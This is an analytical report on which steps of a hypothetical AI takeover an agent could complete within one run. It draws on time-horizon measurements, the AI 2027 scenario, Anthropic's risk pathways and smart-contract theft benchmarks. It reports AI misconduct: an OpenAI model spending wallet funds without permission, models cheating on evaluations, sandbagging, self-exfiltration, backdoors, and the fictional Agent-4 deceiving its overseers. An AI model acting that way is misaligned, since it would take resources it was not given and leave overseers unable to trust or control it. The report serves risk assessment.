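# Which steps of an AI takeover could be completed in a single agent episode

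## What an episode is, and when a step fits inside one

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Most scenarios and arguments about takeover break it into steps, such as getting money or passwords, running unauthorised copies of the system, making deals, recruiting people and doing irreversible harm. The systems in these scenarios are agents, which are language models that act in a loop through tools such as a browser, a command line or a bank account. The model picks an action, the software around it carries the action out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

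Most agents work in bounded runs called episodes. Someone gives the agent a task, it works for minutes or hours, then it stops and its working memory disappears. Which steps of a takeover could an agent start and finish within a single episode, and which would need many?

An agent with access to a funded account can send a payment in seconds, and the payment stands after the run ends. But it cannot keep a small business going for months within one run, however capable it is. Even if each task is easy, suppliers reply the next day, rent is due every month, and customers may complain at any time, so something has to be there to respond.

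This difference matters for the stable-goals premise, the assumption in many takeover arguments that an AI holds the same aim throughout a long plan. Some harmful aims may be context-bound, meaning they appear under certain inputs and lapse when those inputs are gone. Such an aim needs to last only until the end of the episode for an AI to complete a payment, but it would have to recur day after day for the AI to run a business.

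### Context windows, summaries and stored memory

The word "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, define it as one complete attempt at a task, from a starting state to success, failure or a time-out. They distinguish it from a session, a continuous stretch of interaction between a user and an agent. One session may contain several episodes, and one episode may span several sessions if the system saves its state in between. They also distinguish the agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the loop, executes the tool calls and stores notes. On their reading of the literature, the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete.

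Within an episode, the model works from its context window, the text it can attend to at one time, which includes its instructions, the commands and their results. When the window fills, many harnesses replace the older material with a summary, a procedure known as compaction. The episode continues, since the agent is still on the same task in the same run, but the agent loses whatever the summary left out. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, warn that compaction silently erases constraints as well as facts. An agent first told to leave a certain database alone may no longer have that instruction several summaries later. A harmful intention picked up early in a run could presumably be lost the same way, though that is an inference from their point and not something they tested.

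Stored memory is whatever the system keeps outside the context window, such as a file, a database, or a note that the harness pastes into the next prompt. Chen and colleagues stress that a large window and a lasting memory are independent of each other. A model may read a very large amount of text at once and still begin every session with no memory of earlier ones. This report uses the broader term "handover" for anything one episode leaves behind that lets a later one continue its work, such as a file, an open account, or a person who has instructions and intends to follow them.

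An experiment by Nijkamp and colleagues shows how far handovers can extend an agent's work. They write that deployed agents get "one context window, then a stop", and the next start is up to the person who asked. So they built a harness that restarts the agent automatically. Their agent spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning, while a human checked in once a day. A timer woke the main agent 211 times. Its context was reset 47 times, and each time it resumed from files. Another 438 worker sessions did the labour under written briefs. Under the definition used here, this was a long chain of episodes joined by handovers, not one ten-day episode. The chain worked because its designers made sure that everything the agent needed was stored outside its context window. The team calls the campaign an existence proof, which seems right for a single deployment. It shows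 that an agent can do multi-episode work when somebody has built the chain on purpose. An agent with an unauthorised aim would have to leave its own handovers, and a later run would have to act on them.

### Carlsmith's two concepts

The literature on AI deception uses "episode" in a more technical sense, and readers who confuse it with the everyday sense can badly misjudge what a model might care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power.

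Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the span of time after an action over which training actively punishes the model for not optimizing. Training works by gradients, small corrections to the model that depend on the reward it received. If no correction ever depended on what happened more than ten minutes after an action, then training never directly pushed the model to optimize for the eleventh minute. The incentivized episode cannot be longer than the whole training run, so for a model trained from 1 January to 1 July it is at most six months, and it may be far shorter.

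The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers have chosen to call an episode, such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user. They give reward at the end of it.

The period labelled an episode often matches the period over which training creates incentives, but it doesn't have to. Carlsmith's example is an agent that each day can either take one point of reward for itself or give ten points to the next day's agent, with each day treated as an episode. Whether training teaches the agent to give the points away depends on the algorithm. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) that Carlsmith cites, simple agents under ordinary policy-gradient training learned to keep the point. Under Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action has brought, some agents ended up giving the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm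 ignores reward from later episodes.

From here on, "episode" means one run of an agent, the intuitive sense of the word. This sense suits a question about work because what a run can finish depends on memory, tools and how long outside processes take, not on the span of time the training gradients covered. Short runs limit how much a model can get done before it has to rely on a handover, but they are not evidence of short-term goals. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins within a ten-minute window could still come to want as many coins as possible over all time.

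### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, runs the best-known measurement of how much an agent can do on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the metric it uses, the time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

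METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lays out the procedure. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear criterion that a computer can check. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times it falls back on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. Then it gives each task to the agent in six independent runs, looks for cheating among the apparent successes, and fits a curve of success against human time:

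p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the chance that the agent completes it, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the fraction t/h equals one, so p is one half for any b.

We can calculate b from two published figures. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person 14 hours 30 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks that take 1 hour 3 minutes. Setting p = 0.8 gives (t/h)^b = 1/4, so b = ln 4 / ln(h/t). With h at 870 minutes and t at 63, that is 1.386 / 2.625, or about 0.53. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours is then 1 / (1 + (4/14.5)^0.53), or about 0.66.

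The same sum for an older model shows what b does. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. That makes b about 0.81, a steeper curve. (METR measured GPT-5 on an earlier, smaller suite, so the comparison is rough.)

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5, chance of success | Claude Opus 4.6, chance of success |
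|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 66% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 37% |

The newer model improves greatly on long tasks but hardly at all on ten-minute ones. Some of that difference may be a measurement artefact. METR (2026) noted in March that errors in the human times tend to raise the 50% figure and lower the 80% figure for the most capable models, which flattens the curve.

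The curve averages success rates across tasks, so an agent can't always succeed by retrying. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with that last group. A commenter on the February 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* observed that a user needs a higher success rate where failure has serious consequences or success is hard to verify. The reliability an agent needs therefore depends on the step. It needs very little if it can fail a hundred times undetected, but if its first mistake would set off an alarm, it needs a great deal, and even the 80% horizon overestimates how long a step it can be relied on to complete.

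METR says on its own page that the horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person four hours may take an agent well under an hour. The person in this comparison is able but new to the project, like a freshly hired contractor. A professional who knows the codebase would often need less time.

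### Where the measurements stand in late 2026

For much of 2026, the models' abilities exceeded what METR's task suite could reliably measure. Even after METR enlarged the suite in January, only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

METR's time-horizon estimates had become imprecise by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon fell from 14.5 hours to about 12 when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method on 3 March. Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and did not take the central figure literally. This uncertainty matters far less for a four-hour task than for anything that takes a person a week. If b stays at 0.53,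 the success rate on a four-hour task is 64% with a 12-hour horizon and 66% with a 14.5-hour horizon, and the two ends of the interval give 54% and 81%.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. Metavert reports that in June METR declined to give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

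Two outside analyses have also examined the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The speed of the trend changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results support a fair amount of trust in the trend but little in any single horizon estimate.

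METR responded with a harder test, whose tasks are far longer and more open-ended than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published it on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main result from the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

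The gains are uneven, however. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, similarly reports that agents completed projects worth days or weeks of expert work where progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries, which many steps of a takeover require.

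Figures from ordinary work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. On the curve, a horizon of 40 hours with b at 0.53 would predict 77% on a four-hour task. This gap would be expected if real work is messier than a test suite, and it is a reason to discount the horizon when a step involves other people, unclear goals or somebody trying to stop it.

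### Four questions for every step

Time horizon settles only one of the things that decide whether a step fits into an episode. Each incident, experiment or legal case in the following sections faces four questions:

1. Is the work short enough?
2. Is the groundwork in place at the start?
3. Must the agent wait for other people or outside clocks?
4. Does the result last without upkeep?

The relevant length is that of the longest piece of work that can't be split. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or parallel runs could share them. Likewise, sending a thousand messages to a thousand strangers is one short task repeated. Debugging a complex system is a long task, because each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Of the four answers, this one will go out of date fastest,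 because with tenfold growth a year, a piece of work well out of range in one December may be within range by the next.

Groundwork means access, money or permissions that exist when the run begins, beyond the minimum of a model, a harness and usually an internet connection. Examples include a funded account, a stored password or standing authority to sign for a company. Often a person has supplied these because the agent needs them for its job. If an earlier episode supplied them in pursuit of the same goal, the last step may take one run, but the whole route took several.

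An agent's speed does not shorten waits for outside events, such as a bank's three-day identity check, a manager waking up, or a contract starting on the first of the month, so a faster agent spends a larger share of its time idle. Short waits can fit inside a run if the harness holds it open, but some harnesses do this badly. In the ten-day campaign of Nijkamp and colleagues, a worker session ended before the job it was watching, which left a machine idle until the main agent next woke. A written rule did not prevent a repeat, but a software guard that kept such sessions from ending did. How long a wait one run can absorb therefore depends partly on the harness.

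The last question is whether a step's result lasts after the episode ends. A sent payment needs no further attention. A rented server lasts until the next bill is due, and a hidden foothold in a network lasts until a defender finds it. If a scheduled program or a willing person maintains the result, the agent need not return, but it has then handed over the work, and the answer also depends on whether that program or person keeps doing it.

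The answers sort steps into three classes. A single-episode step can be started and finished in one run from that bare minimum, with a result that lasts. For example, an agent can submit a comment to a public consultation through an open web form. A step that needs groundwork fits into one run only if the access, money or permissions were there when the run began. A multi-episode step requires waiting, upkeep or repeated effort beyond one run, or is too long for the agent to finish in one run.

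By these definitions, the payment from the opening example is a step that needs groundwork. The agent sent it in seconds because somebody had already opened the account, put money in it and given the agent access. If the agent had started with none of these, it would have had to earn or steal the money and perhaps wait for an identity check, and the payment could have taken weeks and many runs.

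## A published takeover scenario, taken step by step

The four questions can be put to a whole takeover story as well as to a single payment, provided the story is concrete enough to split into steps. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote one that is. They started from early 2025, asked repeatedly what would happen next, and attached dates, numbers of copies and rates of progress to the answers. Their fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research and names its models Agent-1 to Agent-5. A fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. (Agent-4 is the name of a model. In the terms used here, each running copy of it is an agent.)

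The plot splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending, in which AI systems take over, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The steps below come from the race ending.

### Ten steps from September 2027 to mid-2030

By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but, outside a narrow area, couldn't distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 develops drives to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the company's rules as annoying constraints.

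| Step | When | What it produces | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent-4 hides its aims and does poor work on safety research | From September 2027 | Continued trust, and time | Aims that differ from the company's; a large share of the company's research |
| 2. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | October 2027, one vote | A role in designing the next model | Inconclusive evidence; a rival two months behind |
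| 3. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests | October to November 2027 | A stronger model with the desired aim | A vast research workforce; a method for setting a model's goals |
| 4. Agent-5 persuades the committee to give it more autonomy | November 2027 | A role in products, lobbying and military work | Access to the company's internal messages; a committee that already feels reassured |
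| 5. Agent-5 becomes an adviser to senior officials | From December 2027, over a few months | Influence over the government | The committee's permission; officials who talk to it for hours a day |
| 6. Agent-5 makes a pact with DeepCent's AI | 2028, no length given | Mutual support against human interests | A rival AI with hidden aims of its own |
| 7. Each AI persuades its own military to back AI-run factories and weapons | 2028 | A million new robots a month by the end of the year | Fear of the other country; trillions of dollars; waived regulations |
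| 8. Both countries replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1 | 2029 | A single AI without a rival | A peace agreement; jointly designed hardware |
| 9. Consensus-1 spreads factories around the world | Late 2029 to mid-2030 | An economy that no longer needs people | Captured governments and media |
| 10. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons | Mid-2030 | The end of human resistance | All of the above |

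The scenario presents only the vote and the final attack as single acts. The vote is made by a committee, not an AI. The committee has the evidence against Agent-4 and decides to carry on, mainly for fear of losing to China. If two members had switched sides, the story would have moved to the slowdown ending. Ordering the attack might take one episode, but the attack depends on almost three years of groundwork. The pact between the two AIs also reads like a single act because it is described in one sentence, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say how long the negotiation lasted.

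The other steps take weeks or months, for different reasons. Concealment needs upkeep. Any copy could later reveal the hidden aim, so every run has to keep it hidden, and in the story OpenBrain's researchers notice warning signs within the month. Designing Agent-5 takes long because the work is enormous. At the 60-fold speed that Kokotajlo and colleagues give for this stage, 300,000 copies do about 1.5 million researcher-years of work in a month. Much of that can run in parallel, but experiments build on earlier results, and the project is limited more by computing power for experiments than by thinking.

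From the fourth step on, the AIs mostly wait for people and factories. Suppose that a run ends when its task does. A copy working at 50 times human speed would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in 48 minutes, so a committee that needs a month to decide would take as long as 900 such runs back to back. If the AIs thought faster, even more runs would pass during each wait, and each would have to pick up where the last left off. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the copies of Agent-5 live through the equivalent of a century in the first half of 2028, while the world around them goes through six months of politics and construction.

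### The stable-goals premise

These ten steps make up one plan only if the same aim drives all of them. *AI 2027* relies heavily on this stable-goals premise. The aim has to be present in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, survive the quick fixes and retraining that OpenBrain applies in October 2027, and then persist through two changes of model, from Agent-4 to Agent-5 and from Agent-5 to Consensus-1. In the closing scene, set in 2035, machines have remade the Earth to suit preferences that Agent-4 acquired in 2027.

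In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the takeover spans many runs rather than a single run lasting years. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in ordinary research. But the collective seeks to preserve itself and gain influence, much as a company outlives its employees, and it has fewer internal factions than any human organisation because its members are copies of one another. Each new copy starts with these drives because training put them into the model's weights, the learned numbers that every copy shares. The copies keep the plan in a shared memory.

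The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* makes the same assumption. MIRI expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to act covertly until it is confident that a first strike would succeed, which requires the AI to keep the same goal until then.

A run that starts afresh could lack only the memory of earlier runs, or it could lack their aim as well, and the two losses affect a takeover story very differently. The slowdown ending shows what happens when memory is lost. The committee has the shared memory bank locked, and half a million copies of Agent-4 fall back on sending each other messages in English. Researchers then isolate frozen versions of the model from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies all give the same simple excuse, that the work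 is too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers press for details, the copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain soon has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

This is fiction, so it shows only what Kokotajlo and colleagues think would happen. Still, the reasoning seems sound. Copies with the same aim can independently arrive at an obvious strategy, but they can't each invent the same elaborate lie. If each copy started afresh, the plot would therefore lose its coordinated deceptions and long projects but keep whatever each copy could work out for itself.

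The scenario does not include a case in which the AI's aim is missing from most runs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about its model Claude Mythos Preview, provides concepts for describing such a case. It distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which one broadly consistent misaligned agent is behind most of what the model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain contexts. These are ends of a spectrum, and Anthropic suggests the fraction of possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation as a rough measure of where a model lies on it.

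Suppose that fraction were 1% for the work Agent-4 does. About 3,000 of its 300,000 copies would hold the harmful aim at any moment, which is plenty for steps that one run can finish. But if each run is an independent draw, the chance that three given runs in a row all hold the aim is one in a million. Designing Agent-5 would be the hardest step, because 99% of the copies working on it would be trying to build the model the company had asked for, and they would be reading the code written by the other 1%.

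The result of that sum depends mostly on the independence assumption, which may be wrong. Anthropic names two conditions under which context-dependent misalignment could still lead to coordination over time. The first misaligned run might gain significant control over what later runs see, in effect by leaving a working handover. Or the same trigger might reliably appear in many similar contexts, as it could if it were in a file that every copy opens.

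The blogger thezvi (2026) also suggests, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a model's recognition that it has a lot to gain could itself trigger the harmful aim. Such a model would behave well in thousands of unimportant runs and badly in the few that mattered, and thezvi doubts that it would be much less dangerous than a consistently misaligned one. Anthropic sees some reason to expect that good opportunities for harm will also trigger the harmful aim, though it expects this overlap to be rare.

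Anthropic still ranks coherent misalignment as more severe, because a model that is misaligned almost everywhere is more likely to be misaligned when a good opportunity arises, and can combine many small actions. But such a model is also easier to detect, because testers have many chances to catch it. A model that is misaligned only under a narrow trigger may pass every test, because it really is well behaved the rest of the time.

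### A developer's own list of steps

Anthropic's risk reports also list the pathways by which Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could cause major harm. The February 2026 report and the August report list the same eight. The April report on Mythos Preview covers only the first six, because Anthropic had not released that model to the general public and limited the analysis to use inside the company. The April report describes the pathways as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for a larger harm later, so they are steps in the sense used here.

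1. **Diffuse sandbagging on safety research.** Sandbagging means deliberately doing poor work. A single instance is easy, but significant harm would need a very high frequency of them, at a rate that still looked like ordinary error.
2. **Targeted undermining of safety research.** The model picks a few important moments, for example by tampering with an experiment so that its result reverses.
3. **Backdoors in code for future misaligned models.** Anthropic thinks a backdoor with a large effect would take significant strategic thinking, many attempts, or both.
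4. **Poisoning the training data of future models.** The model gives its successors harmful aims by corrupting the material they learn from.
5. **Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation.** The model copies its weights to an outside server, then pays for or steals the computing power it needs to keep running.
6. **Persistent rogue internal deployment.** The model runs a copy of itself on the company's own systems, with weaker safeguards, for a sustained period.
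7. **Undermining research at other large AI developers.**
8. **Undermining decisions within major governments.**

Targeted undermining comes closest to fitting inside one run, but someone must first have given the agent access to an experiment worth undermining. Anthropic also includes rogue copies that last less than a few days in this category, and reserves the sixth pathway for those that persist.

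An AI might be able to start self-exfiltration or a rogue deployment in a single run, but it would then have to keep it going. Anthropic expects that maintaining self-exfiltration would take sustained effort on complex tasks, near or beyond the limits of what Mythos Preview could do. METR has since assessed rogue deployment separately in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

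Backdoors and poisoned data hand the attack over to a different model, which has to complete the harm. Anthropic adds that poisoning needs more data than a single transcript can produce, so one lapse would not be enough unless the model also carried out another attack, such as planting a malicious instruction in a widely used internal tool.

The length of a pathway also affects how far anyone can trust the evidence that a model is safe. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that need long, reliable execution without detection, and less about harms from one-off actions. A model that makes frequent mistakes or accidentally reveals its intentions will probably fail somewhere in a long plan, but it may complete a single act. By this reasoning, steps that fit into one episode are the hardest for a developer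 to rule out. In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August it had raised its broad estimate to low and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The list overlaps most with the first half of the story. Agent-4's poor work on safety research matches the first pathway, or the second when the poor work is selective. Its design of Agent-5 is a more direct version of the fourth, since Agent-4 builds the next model itself and doesn't need to slip corrupted data past human developers. Agent-5's advice to officials matches the eighth. The list has no pathways that match the later events involving the factories, the treaty or the weapons. It stops at the point where a later, larger harm becomes possible, because Anthropic expects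 that nearly all the risk within its scope must pass through one of these pathways or something like them.

Escape is on Anthropic's list of pathways, but Agent-4 does not plan to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a misaligned AI would usually lose more than it gained by leaving the data centre, because people would eventually notice, whereas an AI that stays gets to design its successor. Anthropic takes a similar view of Mythos Preview and judges the potential for major harm after an escape to be low compared with most of the other pathways. thezvi rejects that reasoning for Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, and sees no reason to presume that its escape would not be quite bad.

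thezvi also disputes that eight pathways can stand in for the whole risk. If a company thinks of eight dangers and prepares an answer to each, its success against those eight says little about a ninth that it never considered. The objection applies with more force to a novel-like scenario, which follows only one route.

### One path among several

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at its level of detail. A vaguer account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one provides specific hypotheses, which he considers valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. If each of the ten steps had a 90% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 35%. The probability of a takeover by any path would be higher.

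The pact between AIs and the joint successor are part of the plot only because two countries have powerful AIs with different aims. If one company were far ahead, neither step would be needed. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, begins with a four-way race that includes three dominant American companies, so an AI in it has more rivals to bargain with or defeat.

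The largest shortcut in *AI 2027* is an open coup, which Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 could plausibly launch in December 2027, only three months after Agent-4 appears. Agent-5 holds back because people could probably still switch it off, and because it cares far more about reliability than speed. An AI that wants to expand across the galaxy loses almost nothing by waiting a few years. Much of the plot's length after that point therefore comes from the AI's stable goal, which makes waiting worthwhile. An AI whose goal would lapse at the end of the run has no such reason to wait, so it could not sustain the cautious plan and might favour a riskier one with fewer steps.

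## Getting money: theft tests on smart contracts and a shop run for months

An agent can get money by stealing it or earning it, and researchers have tested both. In the theft tests, agents usually have an hour or less to attack simulated copies of blockchains. In the best-known test of earning, Claude models ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for months.

### Theft within an hour

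A blockchain is a public ledger of who owns what, which many computers keep in agreement without a bank in charge. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that holds money and pays it out according to its code. Some smart contracts act as currency exchanges or lenders. A user sends a transaction that specifies the contract and the function to run, and the computers on the network execute it and move the money without an employee reviewing the request. If the code contains a mistake, a stranger may be able to withdraw other people's money. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) notes that the loss is often instant and irreversible. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the crypto assets in smart contracts at more than $100 billion.

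Because the ledger is public, researchers can copy it as it stood on a given day and let an agent attack the copy without moving real money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method for SCONE-bench, published in December 2025 after a project with Anthropic and the research training programme MATS. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. In each run, the agent received the target's source code and had 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that made money from it. The run succeeded if the program earned the agent at least 0.1 Ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, or 0.1 of the equivalent currency on another blockchain.

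Ten models each made eight attempts at every contract. Between them, they stole simulated funds worth $550.1 million from 207 of the 405 contracts (51%). They may have remembered some of these exploits from accounts of famous thefts in their training data. On contracts that were first robbed after the models' training data ended, the success rate was similar, at 56%, but the models stole at most $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts.

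Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between a contract's complexity and the amount stolen from it. The amount depended on how much money the contract held at the time, so a large theft need not take longer than a small one. Skill still matters, though, since GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one flawed contract and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same one.

Every contract in the benchmark was known to have a flaw, but a real thief wouldn't have that assurance. So Xiao and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each against 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two flaws, worth a total of $3,694. GPT-5's runs cost $1.22 each, or $3,476 in total, leaving a profit of $218. About one run in 1,400 found a flaw. An agent that held a harmful aim for a single run, and used that run on one contract from the list, would almost certainly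 steal nothing unless it already knew where to look or could start many other runs.

Taking longer might not have helped. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer emptied the other contract and returned the money to its owners while Xiao and colleagues were still arranging a rescue.

### Stronger models and harder tests

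Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had beaten every other model it tested on an updated SCONE-bench. A Chinese version of the announcement, *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model stole $35 million in simulation, against $20 million for the next-best model. These totals are not directly comparable with December's $4.6 million because the set of contracts had changed.

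*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time limit to 30 minutes and drew on 541 real thefts. For the 200 cases in the theft test, the researchers told the agent which function contained the flaw and what kind it was. The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness, took $57.4 million in simulated funds at a cost of $2.39 per case. On average it made 44% of what the original thief had made. Finding the flaw without help was harder, and the best agent correctly identified its type and location in 37.5% of cases.

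Huang and colleagues also tracked how much money an agent had made at each point in a run. The figure stayed at zero for most of the run while the agent worked out how the contract behaved. Once the agent understood the flaw, it often took the full sum within the next few model calls. A monitor that checked only for missing money would have very little time to react.

Nearly all of their cases consist of a single transaction, which the blockchain executes either completely or not at all. Single transactions are so common partly because the public archive behind the benchmark, which also supplied SCONE-bench's contracts, reproduces each theft as one short test and so leaves out attacks that take several transactions with a delay in between. The tests show that a theft can fit into one run, but not what share of all possible thefts would.

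Peng and colleagues reported much weaker results in March 2026. They tested five agents on 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model tested, so no model could have read about them. Each agent had up to six hours per theft. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, even though the agent that was best at spotting flaws found 65% of them. On EVMbench, which uses flaws from code-review contests, the best agent had succeeded on 72.2% of the theft tasks.

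Memory could explain the difference, but so could the amount of preparation left to the agents. Peng and colleagues gave no hints, and their agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. In SCONE-bench, the agent had the contract's code and balances in its prompt and began each run with a million units of the blockchain's currency. If those were Ether, they were worth more than a billion dollars at any 2025 price. Some thefts need capital, and a real agent would seldom have that much.

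Huang and colleagues offer some evidence against the memory explanation. Claude Opus 4.7's theft score was only slightly lower on thefts from 2025 onwards (38.8%) than on older ones (44.9%). They treat the recent thefts as unseen by every model, which seems too generous because Opus 4.7 could have read about some of them. It is newer than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data ends in June 2025 according to Xiao and colleagues. The models that Peng and colleagues tested are several generations old, so their result of zero is better evidence about the value of a head start than about what agents can do today.

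### An unauthorised wallet at OpenAI

In all of these tests, researchers instructed the agent to steal, and Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safety filters off where they could. The results therefore measure an agent's ability to steal and don't show whether it would take money without being told to. A small incident at OpenAI is relevant to that question.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on 26 June 2026. To test the app, it had to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. The model failed to get free tokens, so it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, and the headline makes the event sound worse than it was. But the model took and spent the tokens within a single task, with no plan that had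 to last beyond the run. It could do this because it had access to a funded wallet and the fee was due in the currency the wallet held.

Robbing a smart contract involves the same fees. An agent that starts with only a model, a harness and an internet connection can create a blockchain account in a second, with no identity check. But the account starts empty, and the agent needs at least a little currency to pay for its first transaction. Under the definitions used here, the theft therefore needs groundwork, though this may be only a few dollars. The rest fits easily in a single episode because the work is short, the network confirms a transaction within seconds or minutes, and nobody has to approve it.

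### The shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 try to earn money by running a small shop made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month of trading. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, wrote to suppliers and answered customers on the company's messaging system. Andon Labs supplied people to fill the shelves for an hourly fee and secretly played the wholesaler. Claudius's instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

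Claudius lost money running the shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a dense metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the losses caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods.

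One customer asked why the shop gave Anthropic employees 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and, after further discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The individual tasks were short and easy, including writing a sensible pricing policy, but Claudius had trouble following that policy over time.

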